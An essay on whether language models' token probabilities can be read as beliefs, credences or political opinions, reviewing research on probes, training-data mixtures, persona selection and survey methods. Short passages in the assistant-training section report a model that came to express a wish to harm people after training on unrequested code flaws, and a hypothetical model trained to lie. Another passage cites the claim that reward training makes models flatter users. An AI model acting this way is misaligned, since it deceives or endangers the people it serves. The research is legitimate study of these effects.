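This is the normalised bridge principle with longer replies included, so it handles synonyms and stray tokens in the same way. It also leaves out refusals, such as a reply that an AI model cannot address the matter. Hofweber and colleagues want a definition that fits any model as it stands, so they don't force models to answer yes or no, which would change either the model or the text it continues. For practical work, they suggest using "yes" and "no" alone. In the Fincher example, that gives .50/.56, or .89, close to the full figure of .90.

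Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedges when determining a model's credence. A model that writes "I am certain" ought to have a high credence, and researchers may want to test whether it does. That test would be partly circular if such phrases helped to determine the credence. Hofweber and colleagues suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the model's own state, and counting only the assertion as assent.

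This is a good reason to keep the two measurements apart, but it doesn't answer Keeling and Street. "Probably" can't be split in this way, because someone who says that Fincher probably directed the film has not asserted that he did. If a model gives "Unlikely" a probability of .90, assent .09 and dissent .01, the formula assigns it a credence of .90 in a proposition that it would usually call unlikely.

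Hofweber and colleagues could reply that they are defining credence, not claiming to detect a hidden state. They do restrict the account to what they call revealed belief, the kind that shows in answers to questions, and they accept that it would fail for a model that can lie. But they also hold that a belief with a higher credence should be harder to give up in the face of new evidence or a conflict with other beliefs. A definition can't make that true, and one would expect it to be false for the "Unlikely" model.

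Rewording causes them more trouble. Their definition uses one fixed question, and they give no reason to prefer it to other wordings. They do discuss negation, and say that if a model's assent to "not p" fails to match its dissent from p, the fault lies in the model's rationality and not in the definition. That defence doesn't work for a model whose answers change with the wording. The proposition p and its negation are two propositions, and each gets one number, even if the numbers are inconsistent. But "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "Fight Club's director was Fincher" express the same proposition. If the formula gives them different numbers, it has the original problem of assigning numbers to sentences rather than a credence to the proposition they express.

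People also answer survey questions differently when the wording changes, and we don't usually conclude that they have no opinions. The Minimal Assent Connection is easiest to defend as an estimate of a model's confidence, on questions where hedged replies are rare and the answer hardly changes with the wording.

### Truth as the norm of belief

Hofweber and colleagues also have a separate argument about which models have beliefs for the formula to measure. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of those representations are beliefs. In their view, truth is the standard of correctness that distinguishes beliefs from other representations. If I'm not head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that I am, but if I believed it, my belief would be defective simply because it is false, even if it made me bolder in the kitchen.

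Hofweber and colleagues accept that a base model might build a detailed picture of the world in order to predict what people write. But the model's task is to match its training text, so if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted that text better, a model using it would still do its task well. They conclude that a base model's internal states should be judged by how well they predict the text rather than by whether they are accurate, and that base models in general have no beliefs.

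They describe three ways that could change. Developers can reward truthful responses after pretraining, connect a model to the world through a camera or another form of perception so that its states respond to how things are, or train it on text selected for being true. In the last case, developers have to choose the text because it is true. If a model just happened to train on accurate text, its function would still be only to match that text.

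Text from the web contradicts itself, so a base model could have a credence above .50 in both a proposition and its negation without doing anything wrong. A model that aims at truth has a reason to avoid such incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues take this reason from the philosopher James Joyce, who proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Credences of .7 in p and .5 in "not p" score .34 if p is true and .74 if it is false. Lowering them to .6 and .4, which sum to 1, improves the scores to .32 and .72.

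The argument about base models faces a difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected human ancestors for having descendants, yet people track the truth at least some of the time. Hofweber and colleagues can agree that base models do too, since their argument is about which standard applies. But if the standard comes from whatever the shaping process rewarded, human beliefs should be judged by reproductive success. Usefulness could explain why evolution favoured true beliefs, but text prediction may favour true representations for the same reason. The argument is therefore convincing about a base model's output, which is right when it matches the text, but much less so about the states that produce it.

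Rewarding a model for saying what raters think is true may not make truth the standard. Suppose most raters believe the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A response that repeats the myth will get a higher reward than one that corrects it, and training will favour internal states that represent what raters believe about brains. Hofweber and colleagues raise this doubt themselves and do not resolve it. They add that perception raises a similar doubt, since a camera captures only how things look.

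One answer appeals to purpose. A thermometer with a badly printed scale is still meant to show the temperature, and developers who ask raters to reward truth may give a model a similar purpose, even though the raters make mistakes. Hofweber and colleagues already rely on purpose when they discuss selected text. But purpose can't be enough, or a coin tossed to settle factual questions would have beliefs. Something must also push the model's states towards the truth when the raters' opinions are wrong. Raters who look things up can do this, as can a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. Where raters share a mistake and nobody checks, training pushes the model's states towards the raters' opinion instead. Raters also reward qualities other than truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

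Reward training is also a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection, because the training that might give a model beliefs changes the probabilities that are supposed to measure them. Suppose a reference model gives "yes" .60 and "no" .40, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reward for "yes" multiplies those odds by 6. The odds become 9 to 1, which makes the credence .90. If the developers halve the penalty strength β, the ideal formula for reward training squares the multiplier to 36, and the credence becomes .98. The evidence about Fincher is the same in both cases, so the rise from .90 to .98 comes from the change in β.

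### Belief in behaviour and in internal states

Interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, bases claims about belief on behaviour as a whole. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) present it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a simulated character, run by a language model, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character's later actions would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. On this view, a high probability for "Yes" is one small piece of behaviour. To credit a model with the belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, an interpretationist would also want it to include the film when someone asks for Fincher's films, and to correct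 a user who names another director. Lederman and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. Wilder, who is beginning to test such ideas on simple decision tasks, recommends that paper and adds that the view needs some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. The interpreter also has to decide whether the beliefs belong to the base model, the model with a particular prompt or one of its personas, since these may behave quite differently.

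Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour provides enough evidence of what a model believes. A researcher can measure how strongly a person believes something by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, and set four standards that it can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the representation to be right about settled facts that the model should know. Coherence requires it to respect logic and survive rewording, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" is classified the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the representation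 when producing its output. For example, if researchers alter the network so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

No single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that scored over 80% on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to more recent models. They found strong accuracy, moderate coherence, and uniformity when the probes were trained on varied data. They also found that changing the representations reliably changed the models' behavior.

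If a belief must be something a system uses in further reasoning, the probability of "Yes" can't be a belief, though it may be evidence of one. The probability comes at the end of the computation, so the network doesn't use it to work out anything else. If the software lowers it by raising the temperature, the network still computes exactly the same logits for the next question about Fincher.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to start from a model's internal representations when deciding what it believes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs, which also depends on how they are disposed to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that identifying beliefs from internal representations alone is too fragile, and that claims about belief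 have to rest on behaviour.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that internal methods also have a practical limit. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, which rules out claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". The truth and what most Westerners believe coincide on capital cities but differ on questions that divide people, so a probe that is accurate about capital cities might be detecting either one.

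## A model trained on mixed political text

A language model learns from writers who contradict one another on divisive questions. Its probability for a continuation can then be an average across those writers that matches none of them.

### Two camps and one probability

Suppose a base model trains on documents about taxing the rich, written by authors from two camps. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Camp L wrote 60% of the documents, and its authors complete "The government should ... taxes on the rich" with "raise" 90% of the time. Camp R wrote the other 40%, and its authors choose "raise" 20% of the time and "lower" otherwise. With no clue to who is writing, the best prediction is

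p("raise") = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Predicting "raise" with 62% probability is exactly right by the standard of pretraining, because 62% of the completions are "raise". But reading that probability as mild support for higher taxes attributes to the model a moderate opinion that nobody in the training text holds, since the L authors are strongly in favour and the R authors are mostly against.

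Now put a sentence in front of the prompt, say a cheerful remark about the start of deer season. L authors open a document this way with a probability of 0.01, and R authors with a probability of 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an L author is writing:

p(L | opening) = (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.006 / 0.086 ≈ 0.07

p("raise" | opening) ≈ 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.2 ≈ 0.25

The remark about deer lowered the probability of "raise" from 0.62 to 0.25 only by changing the model's estimate of who is writing. If 0.62 had been a credence that the government should raise taxes, the remark would have been a poor reason to lower it, because it gave the model no information about taxes.

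The probability of "raise" also depends on how much each camp writes. If every L author writes twice as many documents and nobody changes their mind, camp L's share of the documents rises from 60% to 75% (120 out of 160), and the probability rises to 0.725. Copying L's documents onto more websites would have the same effect, unless the developers removed the duplicates.

### A second answer from the same author

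A population with no camps at all can produce the same 0.62. Imagine that every author is undecided and writes "raise" 62% of the time, choosing afresh on each occasion. The model's prediction for a single answer is identical in the two populations, so no amount of staring at that number will tell them apart. A second answer from the same author will:

| Probability of "raise" | Two camps | Every author undecided |
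| --- | --- | --- |
| In the first answer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| In the second answer, if the first was "raise" | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| In the second answer, if the first was "lower" | 0.31 | 0.62 |

In the divided population, a first "raise" increases the chance that the author belongs to camp L from 0.60 to 0.87, which makes another "raise" more likely. In the undecided population, there is nothing to learn about the author, so the first answer doesn't help predict the next one.

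*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. The model is trained on pairs of independent answers to the same question, and is given one answer when it predicts the other. If seeing the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the model was missing information about the question. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives heads a probability of 50%. It may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Seeing one toss would help it predict the next only in the second case.

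Their measure of what is missing, for an answer y, is

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

For the two camps, V is 0.62 × (0.81 − 0.62), or about 0.118, and for the undecided authors it is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true one. In the political example, the model's 0.62 is 0.28 from an L author's rate and 0.42 from an R author's, and the average of the squares, weighted 60 to 40, is also 0.118.

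V depends on what the two answers in a pair have in common. If they came from two authors picked at random, the first answer would give no information about the second, and V would be zero even if the population were split into two hostile camps. That would be the right result for a model of the whole population, which has nothing left to learn about that population, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know what a particular author thinks.

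In one of the paper's experiments, the location of unsafe ice is a hidden fact, much like the author's camp. Expert demonstrators cross a simulated frozen lake and always know where the ice is unsafe, but the model sees the unsafe patch only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair share the same patch, so when it is hidden, the first path is evidence of where it is. Johnson and colleagues rejected any path whose probability changed too much once the model saw the first path. When the patch was hidden, the remaining paths were those that avoided the lake altogether.

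They also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "That's an even number" a probability of about 0.025, which rose to 0.048 after it was shown that same answer. It gave "Sure, that's six" about 0.008, which rose to 0.032. Both initial probabilities are tiny, partly because there are many true ways to describe a digit. Dividing the initial probability by the later one removes that effect and gives 0.53 for "even" and 0.25 for "six". This ratio is much closer to confidence in the everyday sense than the raw probability. In a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on how often such statements are false. In the test, the rate of false statements was generally a little below that limit.

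The method needs pairs of independent answers by one person to the same question. These are rare on the web, so developers would have to collect them. Asking an ordinary model the same question twice in one conversation isn't a good substitute, because people avoid contradicting themselves. Even an undecided author who has just written "raise" will probably write it again, so a model that has learned this pattern will appear to have detected that the author belongs to a political camp.

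### The incoherent encyclopedia

Ordinary documents do give a model something like the first answer of a pair, because one person usually writes the whole document and holds the same opinions throughout. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested what a network does with this consistency. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the propositions that contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions that the author believes, with no label for the author's type.

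Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, called its hidden state. In this model, the hidden state held 512 numbers.

If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, then at the start of an article, a good predictor should give the next proposition an equal chance of coming from A's set or B's. One proposition from A's set rules out a B-type author and makes an A-type author twice as likely as an O-type, so the chance that the next proposition also comes from A's set is 5/6. After four propositions in a row from A's set, that chance is 0.97. The same network could therefore give "cats are mammals" a low probability in one article and a high probability in another, although the facts about cats are the same.

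The trained network behaved much like this. When Andreas sampled articles from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds of the original. A linear classifier applied to the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. That is about the highest accuracy possible if each proposition is one token and the sets don't overlap. An O-type author will pick five propositions in a row from the same set one time in sixteen, and in those cases, about 2% of all articles, the text doesn't reveal the author's type.

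He then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. Changing the information in the state changed the text, so the network was using that information.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles don't share a coherent view of the toy world they describe. It can still act like an A-type author when the context calls for one. In a footnote, he extends this to real models trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs. He says there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to encode a belief about any proposition, and that the beliefs belong only to the authors it is modelling at the time.

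I find this convincing for the propositions on which the authors disagree.

The argument from conflict is weaker for propositions that every author accepts, because it depends on authors disagreeing. The encyclopedia is also far simpler than real text. Its authors list facts at random, and never argue, joke, quote an opponent or lie. Andreas describes the evidence from real models as covering narrow slices of belief and intention.

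### The same effect in real text

Product reviews are a natural version of the encyclopedia, since reviewers disagree about whether products are good but each review mostly sticks to one opinion. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews, so it would be strange to ask which of these expressed the network's own opinion.

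The effect also appears with factual questions. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included facts about the test questions. Like the remark about deer season, the added text changed the kind of author the model was predicting.

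Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for internal representations of political camps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, a probe on the model's internal activity could tell which was which about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many tweets have no political content, which lowers the second. The probe may also be detecting each party's favourite topics and phrases as much as its opinions.

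Tam then pushed the model's activity along the direction the probe had found while the model continued prompts such as "Medicare for All would", which refers to a proposal for public health insurance covering every American. The model described fairer and more effective healthcare when pushed left. When pushed right, it continued with "a nightmare for taxpayers", in a made-up quotation from a real Republican congressman. The invented attribution fits Andreas's account rather well, because the model produced a speaker to go with the view.

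The model didn't reverse its position on every issue. It opposed repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, whichever way Tam pushed it. Even with the partisan component removed, its opinions weren't neutral. It called Medicare for All a step back for patients, a conservative position, and warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, a liberal one.

### Changing the mixture by further training

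In the invented example, more text from camp L raises the probability of "raise". Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran a real experiment of this kind on models that are now very old. They collected six bodies of text of similar size, one from news sites and one from Reddit for each of the left, centre and right. They then trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each body of text separately. Since everything else stayed the same, differences between the resulting versions of each model must come from the text.

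They measured political position with the political compass test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ... with this statement" and compared the total probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "disagree". They counted the response as strong agreement if the total for the agreeing words was more than 0.3 higher.

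Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text to the right. The largest shift that Feng and colleagues report came from left-wing Reddit, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. Training for longer on more partisan text did not drive the scores towards the extremes.

Under the rule for strong agreement, a mixture of views can easily be mistaken for an attitude. If we count "raise" as agreement and "lower" as disagreement, the gap between the two camps is at first 0.62 − 0.38, or 0.24, which counts as plain agreement. After the L authors double their output, the gap is 0.725 − 0.275, or 0.45, which counts as strong agreement, even though no author feels more strongly than before.

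Feng and colleagues acknowledge problems with the test. It focuses on Western debates, critics have called its statements vague and its scoring unclear, and its two scores can't represent someone who is liberal on one issue and conservative on another.

### What the training text of a modern model contains

Most developers don't publish their training data, so nobody outside can check how it is divided between camps. OLMo 2, a family of models released with its full training data, is an exception. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took large samples from each stage and used another language model to label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

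| Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Later pretraining on filtered text | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Sample responses | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12 |
| Preferred and rejected responses | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6 |

The great majority of documents are neutral, mostly because they have nothing to do with politics. The labels are also imperfect. The model that assigned them scored 71% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, when tested on news articles labelled by hand.

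The left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in their sources. Established news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones in the main pretraining text, compared with 14% and 1% in the later, filtered text. Filtering for quality can therefore change the political mixture unintentionally.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the training text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They scored the text from −1 to 1 on each policy by subtracting the number of documents opposing it from the number supporting it, then dividing by the total of the two. The invented example would score 0.24 on raising taxes. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation between the text's scores and the models' was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was already 0.88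 for the base model and its main pretraining text, so they suggest that political leanings form during pretraining.

That is what one would expect if the models were reproducing a mixture, but the correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only eight issues. The labelling model did worse at identifying stances on particular policies, where its average F1 was 65%. On several issues, the text at every training stage leans the same way, so a model's answers will correlate with all of it, whichever stage influenced them. The base model's answers favoured an open foreign policy, although its pretraining text took no clear side. Ceron and colleagues say they found a correlation, not a cause. The experiment by Feng and colleagues does show cause, but only for much smaller models.

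### Which party's words are predictable

Another way to study the mixture is to measure the probability a model assigns to real politicians' words, instead of asking it questions. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did this for ten models, using party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. They express improbability in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability of a text. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, speeches in the Portuguese parliament by the centre-left Socialist Party averaged 521 bits, while speeches of matched length by the far-right party Chega averaged 592.

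The pattern held across countries. Lerner and Yvon used manifestos in ten languages to score five party families from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable). With every model, social democrats averaged at least 3.0 and nationalist and radical right parties averaged at most 0.8.

A party's speeches can be predictable because the model has read a lot of them, because they resemble newspaper prose, or because the party's politicians repeat themselves, so the gap doesn't show that the models endorse social democratic views. Even if a model did favor one party, it might predict a dull speech by an opponent more easily than an original one by that party. Lerner and Yvon treat the gap as a question of fairness, and find that models also tend to translate speeches by the less predictable parties less well.

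They also compared base models with their chat versions. On speeches from the European Parliament, the two versions' figures for each party had a correlation of 0.99. They infer that post-training hardly affects political fairness. That seems right for predicting speeches, but people mostly ask chatbots questions. Post-training could change which party a model's answers sound like without changing how well it predicts each party's speeches.

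### What assistant training does to the mixture

One way to think about this is through Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character called the Assistant. In one strict version, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", each training example serves as evidence about who is speaking. It makes characters who would have given that response more probable and other characters less probable.

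This is the same calculation as for the deer-season opening. The odds on an L author start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Suppose developers train the model on five responses, none of them about taxes, and that an L author would be three times as likely as an R author to write each one. The odds become 1.5 × 3⁵, or about 365 to 1, and the probability of "raise" rises to 0.90. That probability is now how often one kind of character writes "raise", rather than an average over people who disagree, so it is some evidence of that character's opinion.

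Some of the evidence for this account comes from training that has unexpected effects. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws in code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for flaws. Marks and colleagues explain that adding flaws unasked suggests a malicious author, whereas adding them on request suggests only an obliging one. Studies of models' internal activity also support the account. In one, a feature that was more active in models with this kind of harmful behaviour also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

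Marks and colleagues ran a more direct test using token probabilities. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and set one of two tasks depending on the result. In one version, heads means a simple problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off at "it came up". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and the sides swapped, it gave a much higher probability to whichever side led to the task the Assistant prefers. The base model it was trained from typically stayed near 50%.

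So post-training can make a token probability reflect a character's preferences. But the token here stands for the result of a coin flip, which doesn't depend on the consequences for the water supply, so it would be wrong to read the 88% as the model's confidence in heads. The preference it does reveal is the Assistant's, even though the words are the user's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, that the network may have acquired preferences of its own, or that it may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like.

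Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven base models and the chat version of each. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, asked each model to choose which country had acted more justifiably, and measured the probabilities of the two answers. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven models had shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, though with only seven models this could be chance.

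Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most. Bladon and Bent report preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so zero is neutral. Qwen's score for China rose from −0.15 in the base model to +2.91 in the chat model, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the bias, and their title rules out the data as the source. But post-training could instead select a bias that some authors in the training text already have. Suppose half the authors side with China 95% of the time and the other half side with its opponent 95% of the time. A base model that averages over them will give each answer a probability of 0.5 and look neutral. If post-training then selects the first half, the score becomes ln(0.95/0.05), or +2.94, even though the model has learned nothing new about China. Bladon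 and Bent accept that their base models may have leanings that the test doesn't reveal. One of the six, Mistral's, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its neutral score is very weak evidence that it has no leaning.

This might also reconcile their result with that of Ceron and colleagues. A base model will look neutral where the political camps in its training text are balanced and lean toward one camp where that camp dominates, as the left does in OLMo 2's text. No one has yet tested this on the same models and issues.

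### How far one character takes over

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version of the account is too strong. Post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. The wider mixture also remains after post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the sentence were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. Token probabilities taken from a chat model outside the chat format may therefore reflect the old mixture, or some blend of it with the Assistant.

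A model might play more than one character even in the chat format. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to play Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth, but no single character would hold all the views in the model's answers. A model could in principle do the same with politics, and sound like one camp on taxes and another on crime.

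The language of the question also matters. Qwen's score for China was +2.91 with the scenarios in English, +1.92 with the same scenarios in Chinese, and about +0.9 in French, so the odds in China's favour fell from 18 to 1 in English to roughly 2.4 to 1 in French. A language model translated the scenarios, and differences in wording may explain part of this. But a person who speaks all three languages would not normally become seven times less sure who was in the right by switching from English to French. The chat model favours China in all three languages, which is some evidence of a stable leaning, but the size of the probability depends on how the question is asked.

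## Opinion surveys that read answer probabilities as a model's views

Bladon and Bent measured bias by comparing the probabilities of two permitted answers. Other researchers have used the same method with whole opinion polls, and often call the result the model's opinions. They give the model a poll question with options labelled A, B, C and D, look up the probability of each letter as the next token, and divide each probability by the total for the four letters. If the letters have probabilities of .30, .15, .04 and .01, the total is .50, and the model's "opinion distribution" is 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%.

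This is the normalised bridge principle with letters in place of "yes" and "no". It discards the probability the model gave to anything else, which is half in this example.

### How closely nine models matched the public

For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls on subjects from guns to personal relationships. The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Since Pew had polled thousands of Americans, Santurkar and colleagues could compare each model's distribution over the answers with that of the public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

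Their measure takes account of the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option costs 1, and moving it by three options costs 3. For a question with N options,

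score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

Averaged over the questions, each of the 60 groups matched the public better than any model did. The base models came closest to people with moderate politics and lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people.

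It would be easy to conclude that post-training had given the models liberal opinions. But text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's newest models at the time, matched liberals less well than the base model davinci did (.721 against .774). It also matched conservatives less well, and by a wider margin (.683 against .773). Text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option a probability above .99, and the score penalises that heavily. In an invented example, a group divides 40/30/20/10 over four options:

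| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Score against the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group itself | .40 | .30 | .20 | .10 | 1 |
| Equal probability for every option | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .83 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .67 |

A model that ignores the question and spreads its probability evenly scores higher than one that always gives the group's most popular answer. Real people would also score badly, because each person gives only one answer. No member of this group could score above .73, the score for always choosing B.

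Santurkar and colleagues noticed the concentration and also compared the models with each group's most common answers. In that comparison, text-davinci-003 came close to the typical views of liberals and moderates but lacked the variety of views found among real people in those groups.

### A forecast or a stance

For a base model, the probabilities of the answer letters predict how a document continues. Lettered questions followed by a single letter appear in exams and quizzes as well as polls, and the basic prompt doesn't indicate that a randomly chosen American is answering. A base model could therefore predict text perfectly and still fail to match Pew's figures. Lerner and Yvon also cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues, in which base models' answers varied so much with the phrasing of the prompt that surveys could not measure the models' bias.

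In a post-trained model, the answer letter begins the Assistant's reply, so reading it as a stance is more plausible. Text-davinci-003 gave approval of Joe Biden a probability of about 99%, which is a very poor forecast of the American public but is what we would expect from a single respondent who approves of him. The 99% doesn't measure how strongly the Assistant approves, because reward training can concentrate probability for reasons unrelated to opinion. The stance also varied with the subject, and on religion the same model matched conservatives best.

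Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not view models as having opinions of their own. They use "LM opinions" to mean the opinions of the people who helped shape the models.

### Forecasting groups on purpose

Predicted answers can be useful even if they don't represent anyone's views. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 as a stand-in for human respondents. They turned real survey participants' records into first-person backstories, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had GPT-3 continue the text as that person. They predicted votes from the probabilities of tokens that identify a candidate, such as "Don" for Donald Trump.

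They then combined the predictions in a method they call silicon sampling:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The first factor comes from the model, and the second comes from a representative survey. Using the survey corrects the mixture of authors, which weights people by how much they write. In the earlier two-camp example, camp L wrote 60% of the documents and the model gave "raise" a probability of 0.62. If only 45% of citizens belong to camp L, the corrected forecast is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2, or about 0.52.

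In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Writing as a strong Republican, it described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Writing as a strong Democrat, it described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". Argyle and colleagues mixed such lists with lists by real people and asked 2,873 judges to tell them apart. The judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to humans. GPT-3 could write these lists without endorsing them, just as a pollster can predict how Republicans will vote without being a Republican.

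Researchers can also check forecasts against people's actual answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten more recent open models, using American and German surveys and 32 million simulated responses. On three of the four surveys, making the model write out one of the permitted answers predicted individuals' answers significantly better than reading the probabilities of its first token. Having the model write a percentage for every option worked best for matching the answers of whole groups. First-token probabilities can therefore be a poor choice even for forecasting, which doesn't require the model to agree with the answers it predicts.

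### Letters that disagree with the written answer

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters makes sense if the model is about to write one of them, but a chat model may begin with "Sure" or "I" instead. Suppose "I" has a probability of .97, "C" .018 and "A" .012. The survey method then calculates a 60% preference for C from only 3% of the probability, although the full reply might decline to answer or choose A.

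Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 of the Pew questions and compared each model's most probable answer letter with the option it chose in its written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all. The smallest version refused in 51.4% of its written replies, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found refusal rates as low as 1–2% in other models by using the probabilities of answer letters.

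The most probable letter also depends on parts of the prompt unrelated to the question. When Wang and colleagues included a sample of the answer format that ended with "Answer: C", C was the most probable letter for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time. When they instead told the model to start with a letter, without a sample, C was the most probable 32% of the time. They had shuffled the options, so C stood for different opinions on different trials. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models of all sizes similarly tended to favour the letter A, whatever answer it stood for.

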